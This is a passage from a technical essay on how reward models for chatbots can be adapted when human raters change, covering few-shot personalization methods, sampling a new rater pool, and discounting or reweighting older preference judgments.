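Going from 5 votes to 100 reduces present uncertainty by about three-quarters, but reduces uncertainty ten years ahead by less than a tenth. A statistical report that gives only the present uncertainty can make an old estimate look far more reliable than it is.

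A ten-year forecast is irrelevant for most paid raters because they will have left by then. Their first weeks may be a bigger concern. A new rater who is still learning the instructions could answer consistently, but differently than they would a month later, much as some justices voted differently in their first terms than in the rest of their careers.

Spreading the questions out therefore helps. Under the same assumptions, asking 20 questions at the start would leave an uncertainty of 0.61 after three years, while asking five at the start and five more at the end of each year would leave 0.37. The best schedule depends on how quickly raters change, which a developer could estimate by repeating some of the first questions later.

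## Adapting a reward model to new raters from few comparisons

Several recent methods train a reward model to predict, from the text of two answers, how raters would disagree about them. For a new rater, the developer then only has to estimate that person's tastes, which may take a few dozen comparisons.

### Shared features and personal weights

The most common design replaces the reward model's single score with several, called features. One feature might measure how cautious an answer is and another how detailed it is, although features emerge from training and may not match any everyday concept. Each rater has a list of weights, one per feature, and the rater's score for an answer is

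score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_d × feature d

To learn the features, a developer needs old comparisons labeled with each rater's ID. Training adjusts the shared features and each rater's own weights together. When a new rater arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights.

Suppose the two answers in a pair differ by x₁ on the first feature, x₂ on the second, and so on. Subtracting one score from the other gives w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

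P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d))

The developer knows the differences and the rater's choice, so only the weights are unknown. Estimating them is a case of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The best weights are easy to find because a computer that keeps improving the fit cannot get stuck on worse ones.

Suppose the first answer is one unit more cautious and one unit less detailed than the second. A rater with a weight of 0.5 on caution and 1 on detail has a 38% chance of picking the first answer. A rater with those weights swapped has a 62% chance of picking it.

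The ideal-point model for courts is a special case with two features. Its score difference is α + βθ, where the weight on α is 1 for every justice and the weight on β is θ, which varies by justice.

After n comparisons, each fitted weight has a standard error of about 2/√n, assuming that the answers typically differ by one unit on each feature, the features vary independently and the choices are fairly close. The standard error is about 0.63 after 10 comparisons, 0.37 after 30 and 0.20 after 100. A true weight of 1 would therefore usually be estimated at between about 0.6 and 1.4 after 30 comparisons. Thirty comparisons would be far too few to fit all of a reward model's billions of parameters.

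This estimate assumes more comparisons than features. With fewer comparisons, many lists of weights fit the choices equally well, so the developer has to penalize large weights, stop the fitting early or start from a sensible guess.

### Reward features and simulated raters

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested this design on simulated raters. They chose 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its share of adverbs. Each rater liked or disliked each property and always picked the answer with the better total. The researchers trained a model on the choices of 60 raters and then adapted it to 500 others. They did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own 32 features from the choices.

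An ordinary reward model, with one score for everyone, predicted 62.6% of the new raters' choices. The adapted model did worse at first and then much better:

| Comparisons from each new rater | Accuracy after adaptation | Difference from the shared model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | −7.8 |
| 3 | 57.5% | −5.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | −3.7 |
| 10 | 70.5% | +7.9 |
| 30 | 76.6% | +14.0 |
| 90 | 79.0% | +16.4 |

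With five comparisons or fewer, the developer would have been better off ignoring them and using the shared model. The figure for 30 comparisons has a margin of error of almost 8 points.

The features have to come from data that identifies the raters. Barreto and colleagues also froze all but the last layer of the ordinary reward model and fitted that layer to ten comparisons from each new rater. Accuracy was 62.9%, hardly better than without adaptation. A model trained to predict the average choice can merge all 13 properties into one overall judgment, which leaves little to adjust for a rater who likes some of them and dislikes others. A developer that did not record who made each judgment may therefore be unable to adapt its old reward model this way.

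Showing a chatbot ten of a rater's past choices and asking it to predict the next one did not work either. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, did no better than chance. Newer models might do better, and the preference being tested, a taste for adverbs, is an unusual one.

In one experiment, the new raters came from a different population than the old ones. Each new rater had a 65% chance of liking each property, while the researchers varied this chance for the raters in the training data. The mismatch reduced both models' accuracy, but it reduced the shared model's much more. This suggests that the features can stay useful when a change in the rater pool shifts the average preference.

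The features also worked on answers from chatbots whose answers were not in the training data. Barreto and colleagues had the shared and adapted models each choose the best of up to 40 such answers, and the new raters preferred the adapted model's choice more often. But length and punctuation mean the same thing in any chatbot's answers, and a feature for humor might not carry over as well.

### LoRe and real raters

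In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same design and tested it on real people as well as simulated ones. They started with a public reward model and learned a small set of features from its internal representation of each answer. A rater's weights in LoRe cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

The simulated users came from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten public reward models scored answers from eight chatbots. Each user's preferences were a mixture of the ten models' scores. The real people were 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and about 1,290 participants in PRISM. In each case, the researchers used half the people for training and treated the other half as newcomers.

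| Data | New raters | Comparisons from each | Shared model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different tastes | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 1,000 | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit, 100 comparisons per old rater | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per old rater | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Each pair in the PersonalLLM test contained the user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of eight, which made the test easy enough that even the shared model was right at least 86% of the time.

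On the Reddit data, much of LoRe's advantage seems to come from having more data. In the 100-comparison test, the shared model learned from 2,000 comparisons by old raters. LoRe used those plus 1,000 from new raters, and it was 6.2 points more accurate. With 3,000 comparisons, all from old raters, the shared model reached 64.3%, only 1.9 points below LoRe's 66.2%. A developer with judgments from new raters should therefore also try the simplest option, adding those judgments to the training data of one shared model.

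The 10-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four comparisons per person. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, five comparisons were too few to beat the shared model, even though the raters never contradicted themselves.

### PAL and ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each rater by an ideal point. In the simpler of its two versions, scores fall with the square of the distance from that point, as in the court model.

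Finding a rater's ideal point in a space with many dimensions would normally require many comparisons. PAL needs fewer because it learns a few typical ideal points, called prototypes, and assumes that every other rater's ideal point is a mixture of them. If one prototype is a 100-word answer and another is a 300-word answer, a rater whose mixture is half of each would like 200 words best. For a new rater, the developer estimates only the shares of the mixture. The other version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so a rater can want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another.

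The best-known result comes from a version of the Reddit summary data in which the raters' choices were artificial. Most raters always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one, so a single comparison would be enough to tell which kind of rater someone was. After ten comparisons from each new rater, PAL predicted 91.6% of their choices, while a shared model predicted 55.4%.

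PAL did much worse on real choices. In Bose and colleagues' tests, its accuracy on new raters ranged from 4.9 points above the shared model's to 2 points below it. An earlier version of the paper, *PAL* (2024), reports that in simulations, modeling diverse preferences could reduce accuracy when each rater had supplied too few comparisons.

Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of the existing raters for someone who has not judged anything yet, much as a streaming service might recommend popular films to a new subscriber.

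### Learning where to start

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea further by training the starting weights. Its method, meta reward modeling, repeatedly simulates the arrival of a new rater. It takes an old rater, adjusts a common set of starting weights slightly to fit 10% of that person's comparisons, and tests the adjusted weights on the other 90%. It then changes the common starting weights and the features so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. Raters who remain hard to predict after the adjustment count for more.

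A real newcomer then needs only one or a few steps of

new weights = starting weights − step size × gradient

where the gradient shows how the penalty on the newcomer's comparisons changes with each weight. The starting weights work much like the prior for a newly appointed justice.

Cai and colleagues tested their own method and the earlier ones on PRISM and the Reddit data, again with half of the people as newcomers. Accuracy on the new raters was as follows:

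| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons per old rater |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta reward modeling, older base model | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta reward modeling, newer base model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The fairest comparison uses the older base model, which the shared model in the table also seems to have used. Meta reward modeling gained 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. Using the weights from more than two features made little difference.

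The two papers disagree about LoRe, which beat the shared model on PRISM by 10 points in Bose and colleagues' test but fell 1.1 points short of it in Cai and colleagues' test. The cause is unclear, because both papers used similar base models, kept only people with at least six dialogues and averaged over 20 random splits. Researchers sometimes tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, which could have skewed either paper's results. But Cai and colleagues had a strong incentive to find a large gain for their own method and found less than a point, so my best guess is that four comparisons from a real person add about that much.

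They also report that the model's accuracy was only 37.9% for the 10% of new PRISM users it predicted worst. These people did not necessarily have unusual tastes. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly and each person had ten test comparisons, the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy would still average about 37% by chance.

Researchers have since tried other ways to get more out of a few comparisons. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) continues training while the model is in use, but tested this only on constructed users. *PerSPL* (2026) adds answers the rater has not judged and provisionally labels them with the model's own predictions.

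### What the datasets can show

The PRISM dataset covers many people but has few judgments from each. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.7 conversations per person. Researchers usually reserve half of them for testing, which leaves about three for adaptation. They therefore cannot use PRISM to measure what 30 comparisons from a real person would achieve.

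The Reddit data has the opposite problem, too few raters. Only 40 workers remain after researchers remove those with fewer than 50 judgments. Each of the 40 made around 4,000 judgments, which is plenty for studying one person's taste in summaries but not much help in learning how people differ. If 20 of them are the old raters and 20 the new, the old raters can differ from their average in at most 19 independent ways, and some of those will be due to chance. Each new rater also makes up 5% of the test.

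A few hundred people who each judged a hundred pairs, on the kinds of prompts that chatbots receive, would make a much better test.

### Adapting without retraining

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) turns an ordinary language model into a reward model without changing any of its parameters. The method gives the model labeled examples of good and bad answers and records the average activity in its attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. A search then finds the heads whose recorded activity is most useful for judging answers. To score a new answer, the method inserts the recorded averages into those heads and prompts the model to judge whether the answer meets the criteria. The score is the probability that the model replies "Yes."

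The researchers tested this on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unadapted model as judge | 72.0% |
| 8 examples in the prompt | 74.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 130 examples | 73.6% |
| Activation reward model, 12 examples | 76.1% |
| Activation reward model, 130 examples | 77.2% |

Most of the gain came from the first dozen examples. However, the examples taught the model a criterion, such as what counts as a safe answer, rather than a person's taste. The test had no old or new raters, so it provides no evidence about rater turnover. The closest parallel is a pool of raters who have received new instructions and supplied a few examples of how to apply them.

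The paper argues that the method works best for clearly specified tasks such as safety, and less well for broad ones such as mathematics. But in its own results, accuracy rose by about 2 points on the safety questions in RewardBench and by about 8 on the reasoning questions, and fell slightly on difficult chat questions. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

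### When a few comparisons are not enough

A reward model with frozen features can describe a new rater only in terms of differences that the old data contained. Suppose all the old raters valued accuracy as much as they disliked emojis. Training could then combine the two into one feature, accuracy minus emojis. If one answer is a unit more accurate than another and has a unit more emojis, the two answers score the same on this feature. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance that a new rater will choose the first answer, whatever weight it fits to the feature for that rater. A new rater who likes both accuracy and emojis will choose the first answer almost every time.

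More comparisons from this new rater would not help until the developer retrained the features. One warning sign would be accuracy that levels off well below what the model reaches for the old raters, even though the new rater answers consistently.

Barreto and colleagues point out that PAL also cannot represent a rater whose ideal point lies outside the range of its prototypes, because it models each rater as a mixture of them. With prototypes at 100 and 300 words, the closest PAL can get to a rater who wants 500 words is 300. The weights in their own method can take any value, which makes this problem less likely.

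The comparisons can also be uninformative. If longer answers are always more cautious in the pairs a newcomer judges, a developer cannot tell from the choices whether the person likes length or caution. Suppose the answers differ by one unit on both features in one pair and by two units on both in another. A weight of 1 on length and 0 on caution fits the choices as well as the reverse. But if the next pair contains a long, incautious answer and a short, cautious one, differing by one unit on each feature, the first set of weights gives the long answer a 73% chance of being chosen and the second gives it 27%. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing pairs in which the features vary separately.

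An inconsistent rater gives less information per comparison. If someone goes against their own preference a fifth of the time, as participants did in the hardest kidney cases, the difference between liking and disliking a feature shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size. The developer then needs roughly 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many comparisons, so the 30 that worked fairly well for simulated raters would become more than 80.

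Lee and colleagues try to account for this uncertainty. Their method represents a rater as a range of possible tastes and makes less confident predictions when features point to different answers. Suppose the first answer leads by 3 points on one feature and trails by 1 on another, and the rater weights both equally. The average lead is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of picking the first answer. The method divides the lead by √(1 + π × variance / 8), which lowers the prediction to 65%. This adjustment mainly makes uncertain comparisons count for less during training, and it never changes which answer comes out ahead. Lee and colleagues found that the method beat LoRe, PAL and a shared model on the three datasets Bose and colleagues had used.

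### New raters are not the same as later raters

In all the tests with real people, researchers chose the "new" raters at random from people already in the dataset. These raters belonged to the same population as the old ones and judged answers from the same chatbots under the same instructions. New raters in a real pool would arrive later, perhaps through another contractor, and would judge a newer chatbot.

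A random split shows what happens when similar people replace all the raters at once. The shared models usually lost almost no accuracy. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the shared models' accuracy on old and new raters never differed by more than 0.1 points. In Bose and colleagues' tests, the shared model was 3 points less accurate on new PRISM users but no less accurate on new Reddit raters. OpenAI's loss of 2.8 points on unseen raters is near the top of this range. The shared models in Cai's and Bose's tests probably captured less of their raters' particular tastes than OpenAI's model did, because they learned from fewer comparisons and training changed much less of the underlying model.

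These results suggest that when new raters resemble the people they replace, the reward model loses little accuracy that adaptation could recover. Any gain from adaptation comes mainly from predicting individual raters better than a shared model could, which would have been possible for the old raters too.

For a more realistic test, a developer could split its raters by date. It would learn the features from raters who started before January, adapt the model to those who started later using their first 30 comparisons, and test it on their later judgments. It should also run this test on a shared model retrained on the same new comparisons. Public datasets are poorly suited to this test. Cai and colleagues describe existing benchmarks as mainly static snapshots, and their method assumes that a person's preferences stay the same during adaptation.

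### Estimating a new pool

Most developers train one chatbot for many users, so they have little use for a separate reward model for each rater. They need to know what the new pool prefers overall, and the best way to learn that is different from the best way to learn one rater's preferences.

An individual's weights become more precise with every comparison that person makes. The pool's average does not, because the raters in the sample may be unusual. If the true weights on a feature have a variance of V across the pool, and m raters make n comparisons each, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

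V/m + 4/(m × n)

The second term comes from the standard error of 2/√n for each rater. Increasing n reduces only this term. The table shows four ways to allocate 600 comparisons when V is 1.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Standard error of the pool's average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.09 |

Barreto and colleagues prove a similar result for training a reward model. If the number of raters is fixed, some of the possible error remains no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. For a given total number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when every comparison comes from a different randomly chosen rater.

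Collecting only one comparison per person is rarely practical, since each new rater has to learn the instructions. One comparison also can't show whether a rater is inconsistent or has preferences that the old features don't capture. A reasonable compromise would be to collect a few comparisons from as many new raters as possible and 50 or more from a small random subset. Because most raters would provide only a few comparisons, the developer would estimate the distribution of weights across the pool instead of fitting each person separately.

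Averaging raters' weights can wrongly predict which answer most judgments will favor. Suppose that 70% of raters have a weight of 1 on some feature and 30% have a weight of −4. The average weight is −0.5, so a model using it would rank answers with more of the feature lower. But when two answers differ by one unit of the feature, the first group picks the one with more of it 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time. Together, they pick it in 52% of judgments. A developer can avoid this error by calculating each rater's probability first and then averaging the probabilities.

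The new raters in the sample should be chosen at random from the new pool, not because they were the first to arrive or the quickest to volunteer. Each person should count in proportion to the number of judgments they contribute. If 10% of raters make 80% of the judgments, as on the marketplace that Jain and colleagues studied, a simple random sample of people would give that group 10% of the influence when it should have 80%. Picking judgments at random from the current work and inviting the people who made them would correct this. If the pool draws on several contractors, countries or shifts, each should supply its proper share of the sample.

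The estimate should also include the raters who stayed. If they make 60% of the judgments and prefer a cautious answer 70% of the time, while the newcomers prefer it 45% of the time, the pool as a whole prefers it 60% of the time. A developer who sampled only newcomers would wrongly conclude that the pool no longer favored the cautious answer. The 70% figure can come from old records only if the raters who stayed have not changed their minds, so it is worth having some of them judge the same new pairs as the newcomers.

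## Discounting or reweighting old judgments

A developer that has collected new comparisons must decide what to do with the old ones. If all of them count equally, former raters can outvote current ones. Discarding the old comparisons would waste those that are still valid. A compromise is to give each comparison less weight as it ages, or to reweight the old ones so that each group of raters counts in proportion to its share of the current rater pool.

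### Weighting judgments by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score can change over time:

P(first answer preferred at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁(t) − r₂(t)))

Estimating separate scores for every month would take a lot of data. They therefore estimate only today's scores and treat older comparisons as weaker evidence about them. The training penalty for each comparison becomes

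penalty = γ^age × ordinary penalty

where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and the newest comparisons have an age of 0. If γ is 0.95 a month, a comparison has 54% of its original weight after a year and 29% after two years. It loses half its weight in 13.5 months. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary training.

These weights would work for a reward model, but Son and colleagues tested them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They call their version non-stationary DPO. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it since training began. They measure their method's accuracy by how often the preferred answer in a test pair scores higher.

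### Outdated data or too little data

A low γ gets rid of outdated judgments quickly, but it also leaves less data to learn from. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted judgments that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The table assumes that a developer has collected the same number of judgments every month for many years.

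| γ per month | Time to lose half the weight | Effective amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 3 months' worth |
| 0.7 | 1.9 months | 6 months' worth |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 19 months' worth |
| 0.95 | 13.5 months | 39 months' worth |
| 0.99 | 69 months | 199 months' worth |

The middle column also shows how long a model would take to recover from a sudden reversal. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the first of two answers until some date, and 30% do afterward. The model will rank the pair correctly again once the new judgments outweigh the old ones. That takes more than a year at γ = 0.95 and about two months at γ = 0.7.

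With a discount factor of 0.95, judgments lose weight about as fast as workers left Mechanical Turk, where the half-life was 404 days. This similarity is not a good reason to choose 0.95, because discounting also reduces the weight of judgments by raters who stayed, and a departed rater's judgments are still useful if the replacement has similar preferences.

Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far their method can fall short of the best possible chatbot for today's preferences. They assume that scores are weighted sums of known features. The true weights may change suddenly or gradually, as long as the total change stays within a known maximum. The limit grows with the square root of this maximum and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods need four times as many when preferences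 are fixed.

The proof also gives a formula for γ:

γ = 1 − √(budget / (number of features × number of periods))

The more preferences change, the lower γ should be, but a developer rarely knows in advance how much they will change. The guarantee is also of little use if preferences keep changing at a steady rate, because the budget then grows as fast as the data and the limit rises instead of falling.

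### Simulated changes of preference

In their first simulation, Son and colleagues generated 20 comparisons in each of 100 periods. Preferences stayed fixed for the first third, changed gradually during the second and stayed fixed during the last. Discounting kept accuracy above 80% for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worse. The formula from the proof would give a γ of about 0.94.

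Values above 0.97 produced results closer to ordinary DPO because they give recent periods less of the total weight. At 0.97, the last third of the periods has about two-thirds of the weight, but at 0.99 it has less than half.

They also tried a sliding window, which keeps only the comparisons from the most recent periods. It worked best with a window of 33 periods, about as long as preferences had been stable. Shorter windows slowed training because they left less data, and longer ones included conflicting judgments. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting than the sliding window was to its length.

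The other experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, with public reward models or national survey results to simulate changing raters. In one, the reward model PairRM chose the better answer until a set period, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose it afterward. The latest switch tested came at period 81 of 100, so only 20% of the training comparisons reflected the new preferences. With γ at 0.95, those comparisons had 65% of the weight.

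Discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 points when the switch came late and reversed nearly every verdict. When the switch reversed 70% of verdicts or fewer, ordinary training did about as well. Turnover among similar raters probably reverses far fewer, since OpenAI's reward model was only 2.8 points less accurate on raters it had not seen. However, discounting did no harm in a test with no switch.

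In another experiment, the labels switched from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score. Discounting again helped most when the switch was recent. But the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, using about 0.91 for a switch at period 50 and 0.77 for one at period 80. A developer could do something similar after rewriting its instructions to raters, but a slow change in the raters themselves would have no such date. When the labels changed gradually, discounting still improved accuracy by more than 10 points.

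The last experiment used survey answers from different countries. The preferences gradually shifted from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the chatbot could learn the trend itself, made little difference.

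### When only some people change

Discounting by age lowers the weight of old judgments regardless of what they are about. If raters have changed their minds about length but not about accuracy, their old judgments of accuracy lose weight unnecessarily. A topic that appears only in old comparisons also loses influence, even though the developer has no newer evidence about it.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system meant to forget old judgments more selectively. The system shows a user one of four chatbot answers and learns from the user's rating of it. To choose an answer, it predicts the user's rating of each one and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that it sometimes tries answers it has little data on. The bonus is larger for users whose recent ratings the system predicted badly.

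Each new rating normally raises the system's confidence in its predictions for similar users and answers. If its prediction of the rating was further off than usual for that user, the system lowers its confidence for similar cases only. It is then more likely to try similar answers again and detect what has changed.

They tested this on about 1,500 people in PRISM. After training a small model on half of each person's data, they reversed all the ratings from 25%, 50% or 75% of the people, so their favorite answers became their least favorite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

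| Users who reversed | Random choice | Old model, never updated | Updated model, no uncertainty bonus | PEARL without selective forgetting | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.667 |

When 75% of users reversed their preferences, the old model did worse than random choice. Updating it helped most in the two harder tests. Selective forgetting added 2.5 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale in those tests, but only 0.2 points when 25% of users reversed their preferences.

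When no users changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the updated model without the bonus scored 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance. But trying uncertain answers can lower performance at first. With 25% of users reversed, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the simpler model after one pass through the interactions. With 50% reversed, both were about as good as random choice after one pass. In these two tests, PEARL took the lead only after repeated passes through the same interactions, which a real service cannot make. With 75% reversed, PEARL was already 4.7 points ahead after one pass.

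The advantage of selective forgetting also nearly disappeared when the reversal was gradual. PEARL finished at 0.641, and the version without selective forgetting finished at 0.639.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested methods that forget everything at the same rate. With half the users reversed, these scored between 0.544 and 0.614, no better than the 0.616 for PEARL without selective forgetting. This is weak evidence against Son and colleagues' method, though. The sliding windows held at most 1,000 interactions. The stronger of the two discounts halved an observation's influence after 69 interactions, although the system was serving about 1,500 people. The discounts also applied to the system's confidence rather than to the weights of its training data.

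The experiment also didn't quite test the paper's motivating example, a user who starts to want longer answers but still cares just as much about accuracy. The simulated users instead reversed every rating. The most useful idea for developers may be to look for kinds of comparisons that the old reward model suddenly predicts badly, and to collect new judgments on those first.

### Reweighting by group

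If only the mix of raters has changed, none of the old judgments are wrong, but some groups have too many of them. The developer can correct this by multiplying each judgment's training penalty by

weight = group's present share / group's share of the old judgments

Suppose that group A made 750 of 1,000 old judgments and group B made 250, and that A's share of the pool of raters has since fallen from 75% to 25%. Each of A's judgments gets a weight of one third, and each of B's gets a weight of 3. If A prefers a cautious answer 80% of the time and B does 40% of the time, the weighted preference is 50%, which is correct for the new pool and requires no new judgments.

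The result is less precise, because B's 250 judgments now have to represent three-quarters of the pool. The effective sample size is

1,000² / (750 × (1/3)² + 250 × 3²) ≈ 430

The loss is much greater when a group was rare. If A had gone from 95% to 5%, the 1,000 judgments would have an effective sample size of only about 55. A few new judgments from the formerly rare group can recover much of this loss. In the first example, adding 500 judgments from group B would raise the effective sample size from 430 to 1,200. The increase is more than 500 because the old judgments from A would also become more useful.

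If the original 1,000 judgments were all equally old, discounting them by age would not change their average, because every weight would be multiplied by the same number. Discounting has an effect only when there are also newer judgments, so the table adds 500, chosen at random from the new pool. In the first row, only the mix changes. In the second, the mix stays at 75% A, but A's preference for the cautious answer falls from 80% to 60% and B's from 40% to 20%.

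| What changed | Correct answer now | All judgments equal | Old judgments at half weight | Old judgments reweighted by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of raters | 50% | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| The raters' preferences | 50% | 63% | 60% | 63% |

In both cases, discounting moves the estimate only part of the way to the correct value. Cutting the old judgments to a tenth of their weight would bring it to 53%. Reweighting gives the correct value when the mix of raters has changed, but has no effect when the raters have changed their minds.

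So a developer should reweight if the groups still judge as they used to, and discount if they don't. The two-group decomposition can show which is happening, as long as the new judgments include enough from each group. The developer can also combine the methods, for example by discounting only the old judgments of a group that has changed and then reweighting so that each group has its current share.

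Discounting can waste relevant data, as Son and colleagues' experiment with countries shows. A gradual change from American to German opinions produces the same data as a pool in which Germans gradually replace Americans. If the data recorded each rater's country, the developer could keep every German judgment at full weight and drop the American ones, leaving about 50 periods' worth of relevant data. Discounting at 0.95 leaves an effective 39 periods, with some of the weight still on American judgments.

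### What the records allow

A judgment's age is easier to use than the rater's group membership because developers are more likely to have recorded it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compared five well-known datasets and found that only PRISM had both persistent user IDs and survey information about each user. OpenAssistant had IDs but no survey information. They list the other three, including the public voting site Chatbot Arena, as having neither.

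If the developer has only rater IDs, it can still stop counting the judgments of raters who left, or survey those who stayed to learn which groups they belong to. Even when the groups are known, reweighting assumes that the members of a group are interchangeable. If the developer records only nationality and the new German raters are all bankers, the old German judgments may represent them poorly.

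Neither discounting nor reweighting can help if the new raters belong to a group with no recorded judgments. If that group's share of the pool rises from zero to half, the developer has none of its judgments to weight more heavily. Discounting would reduce the influence of the old judgments, but the developer would still have to collect new ones from the group.

### Judgments collected over real time

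All of these changes were simulated, and no published study seems to have tested whether discounting by age improves a reward model on judgments that people made over months or years. The dated batches that Nie and colleagues collected for Meta's AI characters come fairly close to such a test. The old and new judgments in those batches seem to have conflicted very little, so discounting the old ones might have thrown away useful data.

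*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the largest study of changing standards in real judgments. It covers 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad." The study includes only pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

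For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, in case changes in the prompts had caused the rise, and the trend was nearly the same. The share also rose on easy English prompts, though somewhat less.

A change in who was voting cannot explain it either. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter with their own earlier votes. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Reweighting by group would therefore not have removed the trend. (The study identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.)

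Preferences between the two answers changed much less. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no trend. The margin of error over those seven and a half months was about ±2 points, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but there were few votes then, on a small set of early models.

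This is what we would expect if people raised their standards without changing their tastes. Suppose two voters would both score one answer 6 out of 10 and another 4. A voter who accepts anything above 5 will vote for the first answer, and one who wants at least a 7 will reject both, even though they agree that the first is better.

In 2024, discounting old judgments might therefore have done little to improve a reward model that learns only which answer won. But the evidence is indirect, because the stronger model's share of votes could stay the same even if voters came to care less about length and more about accuracy, as long as the stronger models were better at both. Chen and colleagues also could not check whether verdicts on particular kinds of answers had reversed, because they had no access to the text of the prompts and answers.

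Judgments of whether an answer is acceptable are more likely to need adjustment. Developers collect these too; Meta's raters, for instance, marked whether a character had wrongly refused a request or given a formulaic response. If standards for such labels rise as they did on Chatbot Arena, an old "acceptable" label reflects a lower standard than a new one.

Discounting is a crude remedy when everyone's standards rise together, because the developer can measure the shift and subtract it. For each of 18 models, Chen and colleagues used votes on pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Subtracting these estimates reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 and left all the old votes at full weight.

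The right adjustment depends on how the developer will use the old labels. A developer checking whether a chatbot has gotten worse should hold the standard fixed, while one training a chatbot for today's users should update the old labels to match the current standard.

A developer with dated comparisons could test age discounting by training reward models with several values of γ, including 1, on everything except the latest month, then checking which model best predicts that month's judgments. Repeating this for several months would show whether the best value is stable. The repeated sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?* would allow only a small version of this test, because they cover little more than eight days. If γ = 1 consistently gives the best predictions on a longer record, the old judgments should keep their full weight.

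## Replacing the written rules or the model that applies them

When a developer rewrites its instructions for raters, the same raters may immediately reverse some of their judgments. A reward model trained on their earlier comparisons will keep scoring responses by the old rules, which it learned from those comparisons rather than from the written instructions.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the same problem in safety classifiers, models that sort text into safe and unsafe. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labeled examples, without the policy that the labelers followed. It infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

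Suppose the old instructions asked for cautious answers to medical questions and the new ones ask for direct answers. Adding new comparisons may not be enough, because the old ones can outnumber them. Giving older comparisons less weight would also reduce the influence of judgments about jokes and computer code, which the new instructions don't affect. It would be better to find the comparisons that the new rule affects and have raters judge them again.

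### When new rules take effect

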